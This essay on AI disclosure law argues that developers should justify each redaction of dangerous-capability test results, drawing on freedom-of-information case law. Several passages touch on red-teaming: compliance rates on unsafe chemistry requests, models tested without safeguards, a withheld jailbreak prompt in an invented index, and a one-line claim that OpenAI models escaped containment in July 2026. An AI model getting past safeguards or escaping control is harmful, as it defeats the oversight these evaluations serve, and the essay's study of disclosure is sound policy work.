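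A developer could cite both rulings against a duty to publish the interpretation of a dangerous-capability test. Interpreting a test means judging whether the remaining danger is acceptable, which goes beyond reporting a fact such as that the model solved 14 of 20 tasks. California could answer that the earlier laws required companies to evaluate other people's speech, while in a risk report a company evaluates its own product.

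### xAI's lawsuit

The first major test is a pending challenge to a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. On the property claim, he found that xAI had not shown that such general summaries threatened any trade secret, according to Musser. On the speech claim, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he applied the *Central Hudson* standard instead of *Zauderer*, which is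 easier for the government to meet, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on speech.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which had not published a decision by November 28, 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), supporting California, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and argues that *Zauderer* should apply. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief for a relaxed standard, on the ground that developers control what the public can learn about their systems.

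The ruling will not directly decide whether SB 53 survives, but its reasoning could. Courts review rules on commercial speech more leniently partly because such speech informs customers. Preventing a mass killing is a far weightier aim than helping customers compare products, but the more a state stresses the danger to everyone else, the more easily a developer can argue that the disclosure isn't commercial at all. Judges might then apply strict scrutiny. The state would have a compelling interest, but it would have to show that nothing less than publication would be enough.

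### Explaining a redaction or publishing the result

Explaining a redaction reveals less than publishing the result, so a duty to explain should be easier to defend against a property claim. It may not be easier to defend against a free-speech claim, because the company would have to give reasons and perhaps opinions, not just a factual score.

The Oregon judges disagreed over this kind of difference. The law requires drug companies to report figures, such as a drug's sales revenue, and to explain in a narrative why they raised its price. Koh and Bea both accepted the requirement to report several of the figures. Koh, writing for the majority, also upheld the narrative requirement under *Central Hudson*, while Bea would have struck it down under strict scrutiny. A judge who shared Bea's view might let a law require AI developers to report a test score but not to explain in writing why the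 transcripts must stay secret.

Requiring developers to explain what they withhold is easier to defend because they can publish the passage instead. Letting them send the explanation to an official rather than post it also makes the requirement easier to defend. Koh noted that courts have repeatedly treated filing information with the state, which then publishes it, as less intrusive than making the company publish it. SB 53 takes the more intrusive approach by having developers publish their explanations for redactions themselves.

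Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. An entry that gave the length of a withheld passage, its subject, the exemption claimed and the evidence of harm would mostly follow that advice, and would be legally safer than a general statement about the dangers of AI. But a duty to explain redactions usually depends on a duty to publish, so it might have nothing to apply to if a court struck down the publication duty.

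### Proportionality in Europe

In the European Union, developers would rely mainly on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. A law may limit either right if it pursues a genuine public interest and the limit is proportionate. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also allows laws that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to the public or to officials.

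The Court of Justice applied proportionality to a mandatory disclosure rule in *ABNA* (2005). After the mad cow disease crisis, the EU required animal feed makers to print the percentage of each ingredient on the label, with a margin of 15%, and to give customers the exact percentages on request. The court upheld the approximate labels but struck down the duty to give exact figures because it would have exposed the companies' recipes and was not necessary to protect health. By the same reasoning, a developer might have to publish its scores and an outline of its methods but give the exact prompts only to the AI Office.

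## Writing the duty and the refusal notice

A legislature that wants developers to carry the burden of proof must decide what triggers the duty, which records it covers and how much harm justifies secrecy. Defining any one of these loosely can make the others ineffective. Under SB 53, for instance, a developer can avoid the rules on redaction by writing a shorter summary.

### Publication or request

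FOI law works mostly on request. Under the US statute (govinfo), "any person" may ask for a record they can reasonably describe. The ICO, in *The public interest test*, treats the requester's identity and motives as generally irrelevant, because releasing a record to one person in effect releases it to the world.

A right to request documents can reach ones that nobody thought to put on a list. But it is slow, and it depends on somebody knowing what to ask for. Competitors and would-be poisoners could use it as freely as journalists. Public authorities in the UK can refuse requests that are vexatious or cost too much to answer, and a company would need similar protection.

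If the duty instead applied automatically when a developer released a model, the developer would publish a fixed set of records that day and justify any gaps. Nobody would have to wait for an answer. But the legislature would have to list the records in advance, and testing methods change quickly.

US law already combines the two approaches. Agencies must post online any record they have released that people have requested three or more times. An AI law could require developers to publish a core set of records when they release a model, and let anyone request others from the same tests. If requests went through a regulator, it could merge duplicates and reject hopeless ones. This combination is probably best, since the core set would satisfy most readers and the right to request more would discourage developers from keeping it thin.

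The duty should not depend on release when a model stays inside the company. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model can be dangerous before anybody sells it, because someone might steal it or it might escape its containment. OpenAI's models did escape in July 2026. However, publishing test results for an unreleased model would show competitors what the company is developing.

A reasonable compromise would require the developer to file its records with the regulator when staff start using the model for real work, and to publish them on release or six months after filing, whichever came first. Without the six-month limit, a developer could keep the results secret permanently by never releasing the model.

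### Which records

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what developers might give outside evaluators into three levels. For a developer's internal tests, they are roughly as follows:

| Level | What the evaluator receives |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Statements about the tests, including any conflicting results and how testers drew out the model's abilities |
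| Substantial | The method, the number of test questions and the margin of uncertainty around each score |
| Comprehensive | Full internal reports with methods, thresholds and results; transcripts of attempts to provoke bad behaviour; analysis of how well safeguards work |

The duty should cover the comprehensive level, and the developer should have to justify each step down from it. A duty limited to the substantial level would cover little that could help an attacker, but the developer would never have to justify withholding anything beyond that level.

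For biology and chemistry, a regulator could take the detailed list from a reporting standard and update it as methods change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers such a standard for benchmark tests, which give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks. It notes that companies cite these tests to support important claims about risk but vary widely in the details they report.

The list should include every dangerous-capability test the developer started on the model, including those it abandoned or repeated. Otherwise a developer could run five tests and report only the most reassuring result. Drafters should also avoid copying South Africa's exception for preliminary tests.

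A duty that covers only existing records penalises the developers that test most, because a developer that runs no tests has nothing to disclose. To reduce the incentive not to test, the law could list the main risks and require each developer to state which tests it ran for each risk, or that it ran none.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. A test of the finished product shows whether these safeguards work, while a test without them shows what someone could do after getting round them or stealing the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report both, because each result changes the meaning of the other:

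| | With safeguards, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, testers find no dangerous capability** | Probably safe, even as a free download | May be safe, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Without safeguards, testers find a dangerous capability** | May be safe on the company's own servers, if nobody can steal the model or get round its safeguards | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

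They illustrated this with four then-current models. They did not have versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% for knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with at most 15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two equally risky. The sample was small and companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are useful only as an illustration.

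One objection is that a single good argument for safety should be enough, so if a model cannot help anybody make a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that its refusals still help to show whether the safeguards will hold once a later model can help. They concede that making a version without safeguards just to report on it creates something worth stealing, but think tight security can deal with this. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing versions that refused little or nothing, so the duty would add little danger for them.

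*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies should, at a minimum, say publicly whether a model crossed a set threshold, and should consider publishing the scores too. Where more detail would be dangerous, a government institute would receive the full results in confidence and write a public summary.

A law based on the burden of proof should require developers to publish a model's test score by default, because a statement that the model stayed below a threshold doesn't show how close it came. Developers should rarely succeed in arguing that a high score would attract thieves to the model, since announcing that it had crossed the threshold would have much the same effect.

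### Assumptions and outside findings

A score also depends on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart list three for tests of existing models: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the practice task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. They propose that outside experts review the justifications that developers publish.

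They think developers might justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify them for models that act on their own. A disclosure law should therefore let a developer answer that it cannot justify an assumption, which is worth knowing. In the United States, developers should file these answers with an official instead of publishing them, to reduce the risk of a compelled-speech challenge.

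If an outside evaluator wrote the report, the developer should not control what it says. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving the developer a limited time to point out factual errors and a narrowly defined right to redact. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affect its conclusions. That statement is especially useful because the evaluator has read the missing passages and has less reason than the developer to play them down.

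The paper warns that heavier demands could make developers less willing to take part in voluntary assessments. A legal duty could have the same effect, unless the law also required outside testing.

### How much harm is enough

UK law has two standards for how likely harm must be, "would" and "would be likely to". The higher standard, "would", suits commercial claims, because a developer knows its own business and the loss is only money. Neither standard suits a passage that could help somebody cause mass casualties. Few people would publish a transcript that had a 2% chance of leading to thousands of deaths, yet a 2% chance might not meet even the lower standard.

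The law could let developers show a lower likelihood of harm when the possible harm is worse. But it should keep the ICO's requirement of a plausible causal link between disclosing the particular passage and the harm. Otherwise, a developer could justify almost any secret by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous catastrophe.

The regulator also lets an authority consider how often an opportunity for harm would arise, which matters for anything published online. If 100,000 people read a transcript and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to hurt somebody, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%.

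The legislature must also choose which grounds should carry a public interest test. One workable combination would be:

| Ground | Likelihood of harm the developer must show | Public interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety: details that could help someone cause mass harm | A realistic risk, judged together with its severity | No |
| Security of safeguards or company systems | A real and significant risk | Yes |
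| Personal safety of staff and evaluators | A real and significant risk | Yes |
| Commercial confidentiality | More probable than not | Yes, if announced before the tests |

The argument for a test on every ground is that officials sometimes need to release information even when the developer has proved a ground for withholding it. For example, users may be better off knowing about a safeguard failure they can protect themselves against. For weapons instructions, the severity of the harm has already counted in the developer's favour, so a second weighing would seldom change the result, but it would give an official a chance to make a terrible mistake.

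Developers should have to consider each passage separately, using criteria published in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggested that one developer set out such criteria to limit its own discretion. Similarly, UK public bodies may have a general policy on a type of record but must be willing to depart from it. The law should also require each ground to justify withholding by itself, so that a developer cannot combine a weak commercial claim with a weak security claim.

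### The case that ended blanket claims

Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the US Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The commission claimed that three exemptions covered the documents. Its only evidence about their contents was an affidavit giving an official's opinion that they were exempt, and the trial judge accepted it.

The D.C. Circuit sent *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) back to the trial court. Judge Wilkey pointed out that a requester cannot contradict a description of papers he has never seen. A judge could read them privately, but they probably ran to many hundreds of pages, and nobody would be present to argue for release. This gave agencies a reason to claim exemptions for as much as possible and leave the court to work out which claims were valid. Wilkey also called it "preposterous" to contend that every part of the documents was equally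 exempt under all three exemptions claimed.

The court therefore required a detailed justification, divided into manageable parts, and an index linking each part to the passage it concerned. The two sides could then set aside the passages they agreed on, and the judge could rule on the rest one by one. The justification did not have to reveal the secret. Wilkey admitted that the requirement could be a substantial burden and hoped it would persuade agencies to disclose more.

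FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* explains that the *Vaughn* ruling does not require agencies to prepare an index until a case is in court. Protect Democracy got an index of the White House's AI testing records only after it sued. An AI law should require developers to include one with the refusal, because a model may be obsolete by the time a lawsuit forces them to produce the index.

The index also helps enforce partial release, because a developer that must explain each passage will find it harder to withhold a whole file. American agencies must mark how much they have deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if that is technically feasible. This goes further than SB 53, under which developers describe their redactions in general terms. A developer should mark its deletions as the agencies do and state how many pages it is withholding in full.

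Indexing every transcript could be impractical, since a test of an AI agent can produce thousands of pages. In a case summarised by the US Department of Justice, a judge let the government index a representative sample of 23,726 pages. A regulator could allow sampling for transcripts too, provided that it chose the sample itself.

### An invented refusal notice

The following example is invented. A developer releases a model called Heron on March 1, 2027, along with a 46-page report on a biology test of 60 questions. Without safeguards, Heron answered 41 correctly, above the company's threshold of 36. With safeguards, it answered two. The company publishes the method, both scores, the threshold and its interpretation, and withholds five items:

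| Item | Ground | Specific harm | Why partial release fails | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of the 60 questions (pages 12–16) | Public safety | Each names a laboratory step that defeats most beginners; together they show which problems to solve first | The topics are already public, and any more detail would identify the step | March 1, 2030 |
| Heron's answers to 31 questions, including those 25 (pages 17–38) | Public safety | They explain how to correct laboratory errors, in detail that specialists could not find in print | The grades are already public, and the rest is instructions | March 1, 2030 |
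| A prompt that gets past the safeguards (page 41) | Security of safeguards | It still works on the public model | The success rate is already public, and part of the prompt would let readers guess the rest | When the company fixes the flaw, or September 1, 2027 at the latest |
| The mix of data used to train Heron not to refuse (page 44) | Commercial confidentiality | A competitor could copy a method that took eight months to develop | The method's purpose and cost are already public; only the proportions are missing | March 1, 2028 |
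| The names of four outside graders (page 9) | Personal safety | Two received threats after an earlier report | Their qualifications are already public, and their employers' names would identify them | March 1, 2032, or earlier if they consent |

Each entry in the index is a summary, so the notice must also give a fuller reason for each item. Here are two invented reasons for withholding Heron's 31 answers:

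| Boilerplate | Adequate |
|---|---|
| "These transcripts contain sensitive biological information. Disclosure could assist malicious actors and undermine public safety." | "Two virologists who do not work for the company compared all 60 answers with the published literature. They found 31 that would help a beginner correct specific laboratory errors and that they could not find in print. Publication would be likely to help a person with basic training past those errors. The company has released the other 29 answers. The regulator has the virologists' signed report." |

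The boilerplate would fit any biology transcript from any company, so nobody could test it. The adequate reason contains claims that another virologist could check, gives the likelihood of the harm and accounts for the answers that the company released. It reveals no laboratory steps.

In *Refusing a request*, the ICO similarly expects an authority to explain in plain English exactly how disclosure would lead to the harm, and to leave out details only rarely. The notice should also name the person responsible, explain how to complain and, where the public interest test applies, explain how the public interest was weighed. For an outside evaluator's report, it should include the evaluator's view on whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

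Agencies can meet this standard when they have to. The FBI lost in 2021 over the Inspector General's draft report but won when the case went back to the trial court, according to the Department of Justice's *Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022). By then, the FBI had explained how releasing drafts would make the Inspector General's future reports less accurate and confuse readers about the office's final conclusions.

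When a public-safety claim expires, the regulator should check the withheld passages before anyone releases them. If these claims lapsed automatically, as unrenewed confidentiality claims for chemicals do in the United States, weapons instructions could become public because someone missed an email.

### Tests whose existence is secret

Sometimes even an entry in the index would reveal too much. In 1975 newspapers reported that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, supposedly a private research ship, was on a secret operation for the US government, and that the CIA had tried to stop the press from publishing the story. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, requested the CIA's records of those efforts. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed, a reply lawyers still call a "Glomar response".

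The trial judge accepted the reply after reading two secret affidavits. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976) that a judge might have to read such evidence privately. But the CIA first had to explain its position publicly in as much detail as possible, and Phillippi had to have a chance to challenge it. If the position then failed, the agency would have to produce an ordinary index. The new Carter administration gave up the position in 1977, according to the D.C. Circuit's later decision in *Phillippi v. CIA*.

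The ICO's *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information* adds practical limits. A narrow request is more likely to justify this reply than a broad one. Confirming that a financial regulator holds complaints about banks reveals almost nothing, but confirming that it holds complaints about one branch might do real damage. The authority must also give the same reply when it holds no record, or people will work out what the reply means. Where a public interest test applies, the authority must weigh the effect of confirming or denying, not of releasing the contents.

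By these standards, a developer could fairly refuse to say whether it had tested a model on an unpatched flaw in a named bank's software, because a "yes" would show criminals where to look. It could also refuse for a test of an attack method that is not publicly known, or for a government test whose existence is classified. It could not fairly refuse to say whether it had tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons in general, because the answer would barely help an attacker.

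A developer would also lose this option by acknowledging the test. The privacy group EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) describes a case in which the CIA could not refuse to confirm or deny having drone strike records because it had already acknowledged having them. In EPIC's own case against the NSA, widespread news reports were not enough to rule out that reply. A mention in a system card should therefore count as acknowledgement, but a leak to a newspaper should not.

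If developers publish their indexes automatically, nobody asks about a particular test, so a developer would hide one by leaving it out. Readers cannot challenge an omission they do not know about. The law should therefore require developers to give the regulator a complete index and to justify separately each entry missing from the public version. Every public index should also say that it may omit tests, whether or not it does, because a warning that appeared only when a test was missing would reveal the omission.

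## Testing a claim that disclosure would harm security

FOI law has exemptions that let governments withhold records on security grounds. A legislature could not copy most of them for AI developers, because they depend on powers that only a government has. Disputes over these exemptions are still useful because they show how much an agency can explain without revealing what it is withholding.

### Classified records in the United States

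To use Exemption 1, an agency must show that officials properly classified the record under the 2009 executive order. Under the order, the government must own, produce or control the information, and the information must concern one of eight subjects, such as intelligence, weapons of mass destruction or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. An official with the power to classify must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to "identify or describe" the damage. Officials may not classify a record to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

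Agencies that describe the damage disclosure would cause usually win, partly because judges tend to defer to them on national security. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises an April 2026 case in which a law firm sought the Commerce Department's final proposals for adding foreign companies to its export-restrictions list. The department won on a renewed motion by naming specific harms, such as revealing what American intelligence could collect and whom it was targeting.

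Requesters find it hard to use the ban on classifying records for improper purposes, because people who cannot see the records seldom have evidence of why they were classified. Mulvey (2025), in *Court opinions issued Feb. 24, 2024*, describes a dispute over records of an American drone strike in Somalia. The requester argued that officials had classified the records for a prohibited purpose, and the judge rejected the argument for lack of evidence.

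### The Navy's explosives maps

Glen Milner lived near a naval base on Puget Sound, in Washington State, where the Navy stored munitions. In 2003 and 2004 he asked for data and maps showing how far hypothetical explosions there would reach. The Navy refused because it thought disclosure would threaten the security of the base and its neighbours. It had not classified the maps, so it relied mainly on Exemption 2, which covers records about an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices". Since 1981 some courts had stretched those words to cover any internal record that could help people evade the law.

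In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milner v. Department of Navy* (2011), Justice Kagan accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in secrecy and saw no reason to doubt its account of the danger. She still ruled against it, because the exemption it claimed covers personnel matters and the records were maps of potential explosions. She noted that the Navy could instead classify the maps, even after receiving the request, rely on another statute, use Exemption 7(F) or ask Congress for a new exemption.

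Exemption 7(F) covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger anyone's life or physical safety. Justice Alito, who agreed with Kagan, thought that agencies could usually show this danger easily for security records. He thought the harder question was whether they had compiled the records for "law enforcement purposes", a phrase he would have read to include preventing crime. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit accepted an Exemption 7(F) claim for a protocol for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency, although the government had not identified the particular people at risk.

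Congress settled the dispute in *Milner* by letting the Defense Department withhold "critical infrastructure security information". Section 130e of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires a written decision that the information fits the definition and that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the interest in secrecy. If the two interests are equal, the department may withhold the record, which is the opposite of the UK rule. Anyone may ask to see the department's reasons.

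According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Government adapts to loss of "High 2" exemption*, the department decided that the maps would probably help an adversary find and exploit weaknesses in the storage buildings. It acknowledged that people living nearby had a legitimate interest in the maps, but judged the harm much more serious. Milner never got the maps, but he did get about 20 more pages, fuller versions of records he already had, and a plan for dealing with a burning ship. He thought the new statute had given him more than the old reading of Exemption 2.

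Drafters of an AI law should therefore list each security ground on which they want to allow withholding. If they left out public safety, a developer with a transcript that would be dangerous to release would be tempted to claim it was a trade secret, much as the Navy claimed its maps were a personnel matter.

### Britain's two exemptions

Section 24 of the UK Act applies where an exemption is "required" to safeguard national security, which the ICO takes to mean reasonably necessary. An authority must therefore show more than that a record concerns national security, but it need not show that disclosure would lead directly or soon to an attack. The public interest test then applies.

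Section 23, the exemption for the security services, has no harm test, so it protects harmless and dangerous pages equally. It is absolute except for historical records in the public archives.

### What a company could plead

A developer cannot classify its own records, and it is neither a police force nor an intelligence agency. If it holds classified information under a government contract, it must keep that information secret. American law also restricts data on nuclear weapon design, even when a private person produces it. A disclosure law can accommodate both restrictions by exempting whatever another law prohibits the developer from publishing.

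SB 53 lets a developer decide for itself what information to redact to protect national security. A developer is poorly placed to make that judgment. It can explain what someone could learn from a test transcript and who could follow it, but it usually does not know which part of a weapons programme a foreign government still lacks.

A better rule would keep the part of Exemption 7(F) about danger to life, drop the part about law enforcement, and call this ground for withholding "public safety". A developer that withheld results on national security grounds would have to attach a statement from a named official identifying the damage disclosure could cause, as officials must be able to do when they classify a record. The reviewer should be able to question that official, who may have other reasons for wanting a test result withheld.

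### Six questions for a test result

To judge a public-safety claim, a reviewer could put six questions to the developer about each withheld passage:

1. **What could a reader do after disclosure that they could not do before?** The answer should name an obstacle that the passage removes. "It would assist malicious actors" names none.
2. **Who could do it?** A passage that only a trained virologist could follow may add little, because the virologist may already know it. The greatest concern is people who want to cause harm and have most of the skills but lack this piece. A rival developer that wants to catch up is a separate matter.
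3. **How much would it help?** Saving someone an afternoon in the library is different from saving them a year of failed experiments.
4. **Is it already public?** The comparison is with what the same reader could find using search engines, textbooks and the models already on sale.
5. **Can the developer remove the harmful part?** If three lines of a ten-page transcript are dangerous, it should normally publish the rest.
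6. **When does the danger end?** A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has fixed it. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may stay useful for decades.

The full answers would often be as sensitive as the passage, so the developer should give them to the reviewer and publish a summary. The summary can usually identify at least the type of obstacle and the type of reader.

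### Small chances of enormous harm

An invented example shows why a reviewer should accept a lower likelihood of harm when the possible harm is worse. The expected number of deaths is the added chance of an attack multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

| Item | Added chance of an attack if published | Deaths in an attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that gets past a safeguard | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
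| Transcript that corrects laboratory errors | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Overall score on the test | 0.0001% | 100 million | 100 |

The transcript is a hundred times less likely than the prompt to lead to an attack, but its expected toll is 200 times higher. A developer could reasonably withhold the transcript even though publishing it would almost certainly do no harm.

The last row shows how a developer could abuse this reasoning. The developer has no evidence that publishing a score adds a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, but nobody can prove that it doesn't. The same calculation would justify withholding any information, however harmless.

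To prevent this, the reviewer can make the developer break the chance of harm into steps. For the transcript, suppose there is a 1% chance that someone with basic laboratory training and a wish to kill people reads it, a 20% chance that the errors it corrects were what had been stopping them, and a 50% chance that the rest of their plan then works. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%. For the score, the developer has no basis for the second step, because knowing that a model answered 41 of 60 questions does not correct anyone's laboratory errors.

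The developer might reply that a poisoner could use a high score to choose a model. That is at least a specific causal link between disclosure and harm, so the reviewer can examine it. The argument is usually weak, because companies advertise how capable their models are and a poisoner can try several.

Nobody will have reliable figures for most of these steps, so the law should not require them. The developer should still have to give evidence for each step, such as a specialist's opinion that beginners commonly fail at the point covered in the transcript. The reviewer should also consider whether publication would help defenders prevent attacks.

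### From scores to safeguard weaknesses

Applied to the usual contents of a test file, the questions produce roughly these results:

| Item | What an attacker might gain | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A rough idea of which model is most capable | Publish |
| Threshold crossed | Confirmation that the ability exists | Publish, if necessary after a short delay to let defenders prepare |
| Study design | Seldom anything, if the tasks are harmless substitutes | Publish, without the details of any hazardous procedure |
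| Task list | Possibly a guide to which steps are hardest | Publish the topics; withhold wording that identifies a critical step |
| Prompts | Sometimes part of the answer, where an expert wrote the question | Publish the harmless ones |
| Transcripts | Sometimes working instructions | Decide passage by passage |
| Safeguard weaknesses | A way past the safeguards until somebody fixes them | Publish the type of weakness and how often it works; withhold the method until the fix |

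Developers already announce some of the results that sound most sensitive. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Another developer would have trouble arguing that merely acknowledging such a result was too dangerous.

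The same approach applies to the rules of a test. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepts that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no such reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

Developers have another reason to withhold prompts. If the prompts are online, later models may be trained on them and score well from memory, which would spoil the test. This concern is legitimate, but it doesn't mean the prompts are dangerous. A law should make it a separate ground for withholding that expires when the developer retires the test.

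### The bird flu papers

Scientists faced a similar decision in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, the US government's biosecurity advisory board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

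This was a form of partial release. Health officials and flu researchers wanted the missing details so that they could watch for similar changes in wild viruses, but nobody had a workable way to give the details only to them. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board met again in March to consider revised papers, which made clearer that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. The board now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were out by the end of June.

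The reversal suggests that a developer that withholds information defenders need should have to explain how defenders will get it. It also shows the value of a short delay. Publication cannot be undone, so a reviewer in real doubt should be able to hold a passage back for a few months while specialists read it. The reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong, and a third of the board still objected to publishing Fouchier's paper in full.

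### A biology trial with 153 novices

Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by designing a test they can safely publish. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together these represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used harmless substitutes, such as a virus that does not cause disease.

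Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use it along with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Five people in the internet-only group completed the three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four in the group that also had the models (5.2%). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

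Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers caution against treating the result as a worst case.

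The trial is nevertheless a good precedent for disclosure. The researchers registered the design before the participants began and the statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. They published both, along with the results and the analysis code. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The board was not fully independent, since two of the trial's funders, including the industry body Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on it.

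Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers helped design and run the trial. If one of those companies ran a similar trial and claimed that describing it was too dangerous, a reviewer could reasonably ask what was different. The company might have a good answer if its trial used a real pathogen.

Trials like this also provide indirect evidence about transcripts, because the internet-only group shows what people can achieve with public sources. If novices who could question a model for eight weeks gained little from it, a few pages of its answers would probably help similar readers even less. But a developer's experts may have drawn out better answers than a novice could, and publishing the transcripts would give everyone those answers.

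### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

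No disclosure law made the companies justify these choices, but a reviewer could have tested each one. Withholding the methods is the easiest to defend, since the methods might let a reader attack systems still in use.

Whether to disclose the names of the algorithms is harder to decide. An attacker with a powerful model could use them to choose where to look, but defenders could also use them to choose which systems to replace first. The companies advised everyone to follow the government's plan for moving to the new standards, which defenders can do without knowing the names.

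Withholding the timelines is the hardest to defend. The companies gave no specific reason for it, and it is not obvious how an attacker would use a date, unless it hinted at which model had found the weakness. The dates would let outsiders check the companies' assurance that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Under a law that placed the burden of proof on the developer, the developer would need a separate reason for withholding the dates.

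The statement also gives no date for publishing the rest. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but other organisations may take much longer. A reviewer could set a date for reconsidering the claim and postpone that date if too many systems were still exposed.

Partial disclosure can also cause problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had unsettled markets. Naming the algorithms might have reassured people who did not use them and alarmed those who did.

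A company can sometimes prove that it has found a cryptographic attack without publishing the method. If the attack runs quickly enough, a reviewer can create a secret key and challenge the company to recover it. If it only slightly shortens an impossibly long calculation, experts would have to read the proof in private.

Anthropic had been much more open about similar research in July 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication gave criminals little to exploit. A law that exempted "cryptographic research" as a class would have let Anthropic withhold that work too.

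### Harmless pieces that combine

A developer may concede that no single passage is dangerous but claim that several are dangerous together. Lawyers call this the mosaic argument, and it is sometimes right. In Hogan's case, withholding only the identification numbers was enough to stop criminals from combining them with the vehicles' other details.

The US classification order has a similar rule. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the individual items do not and that connection itself meets the standards for classification.

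The Defense Department made a much looser version of the argument about AI records. The journalist Sam Biddle had asked for records on how the team behind Project Maven, the military's AI programme, used Google's technology. The department withheld all of the roughly 5,000 pages under section 130e, which Congress had passed after Milner's case. It told the court that the information, "individually or in the aggregate", would help an adversary identify capabilities and vulnerabilities in the department's approach to AI.

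Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this inadequate in *Biddle v. Department of Defense*, decided in September 2024. The department had not identified the infrastructure at risk, and Kelly noted that an "approach" is not usually considered infrastructure. The department also had not explained how the records would expose a vulnerability, and it wrote only two sentences on whether it could release some of the pages. Because national security might be at stake, Kelly let the department try again with better evidence and did not order it to release anything.

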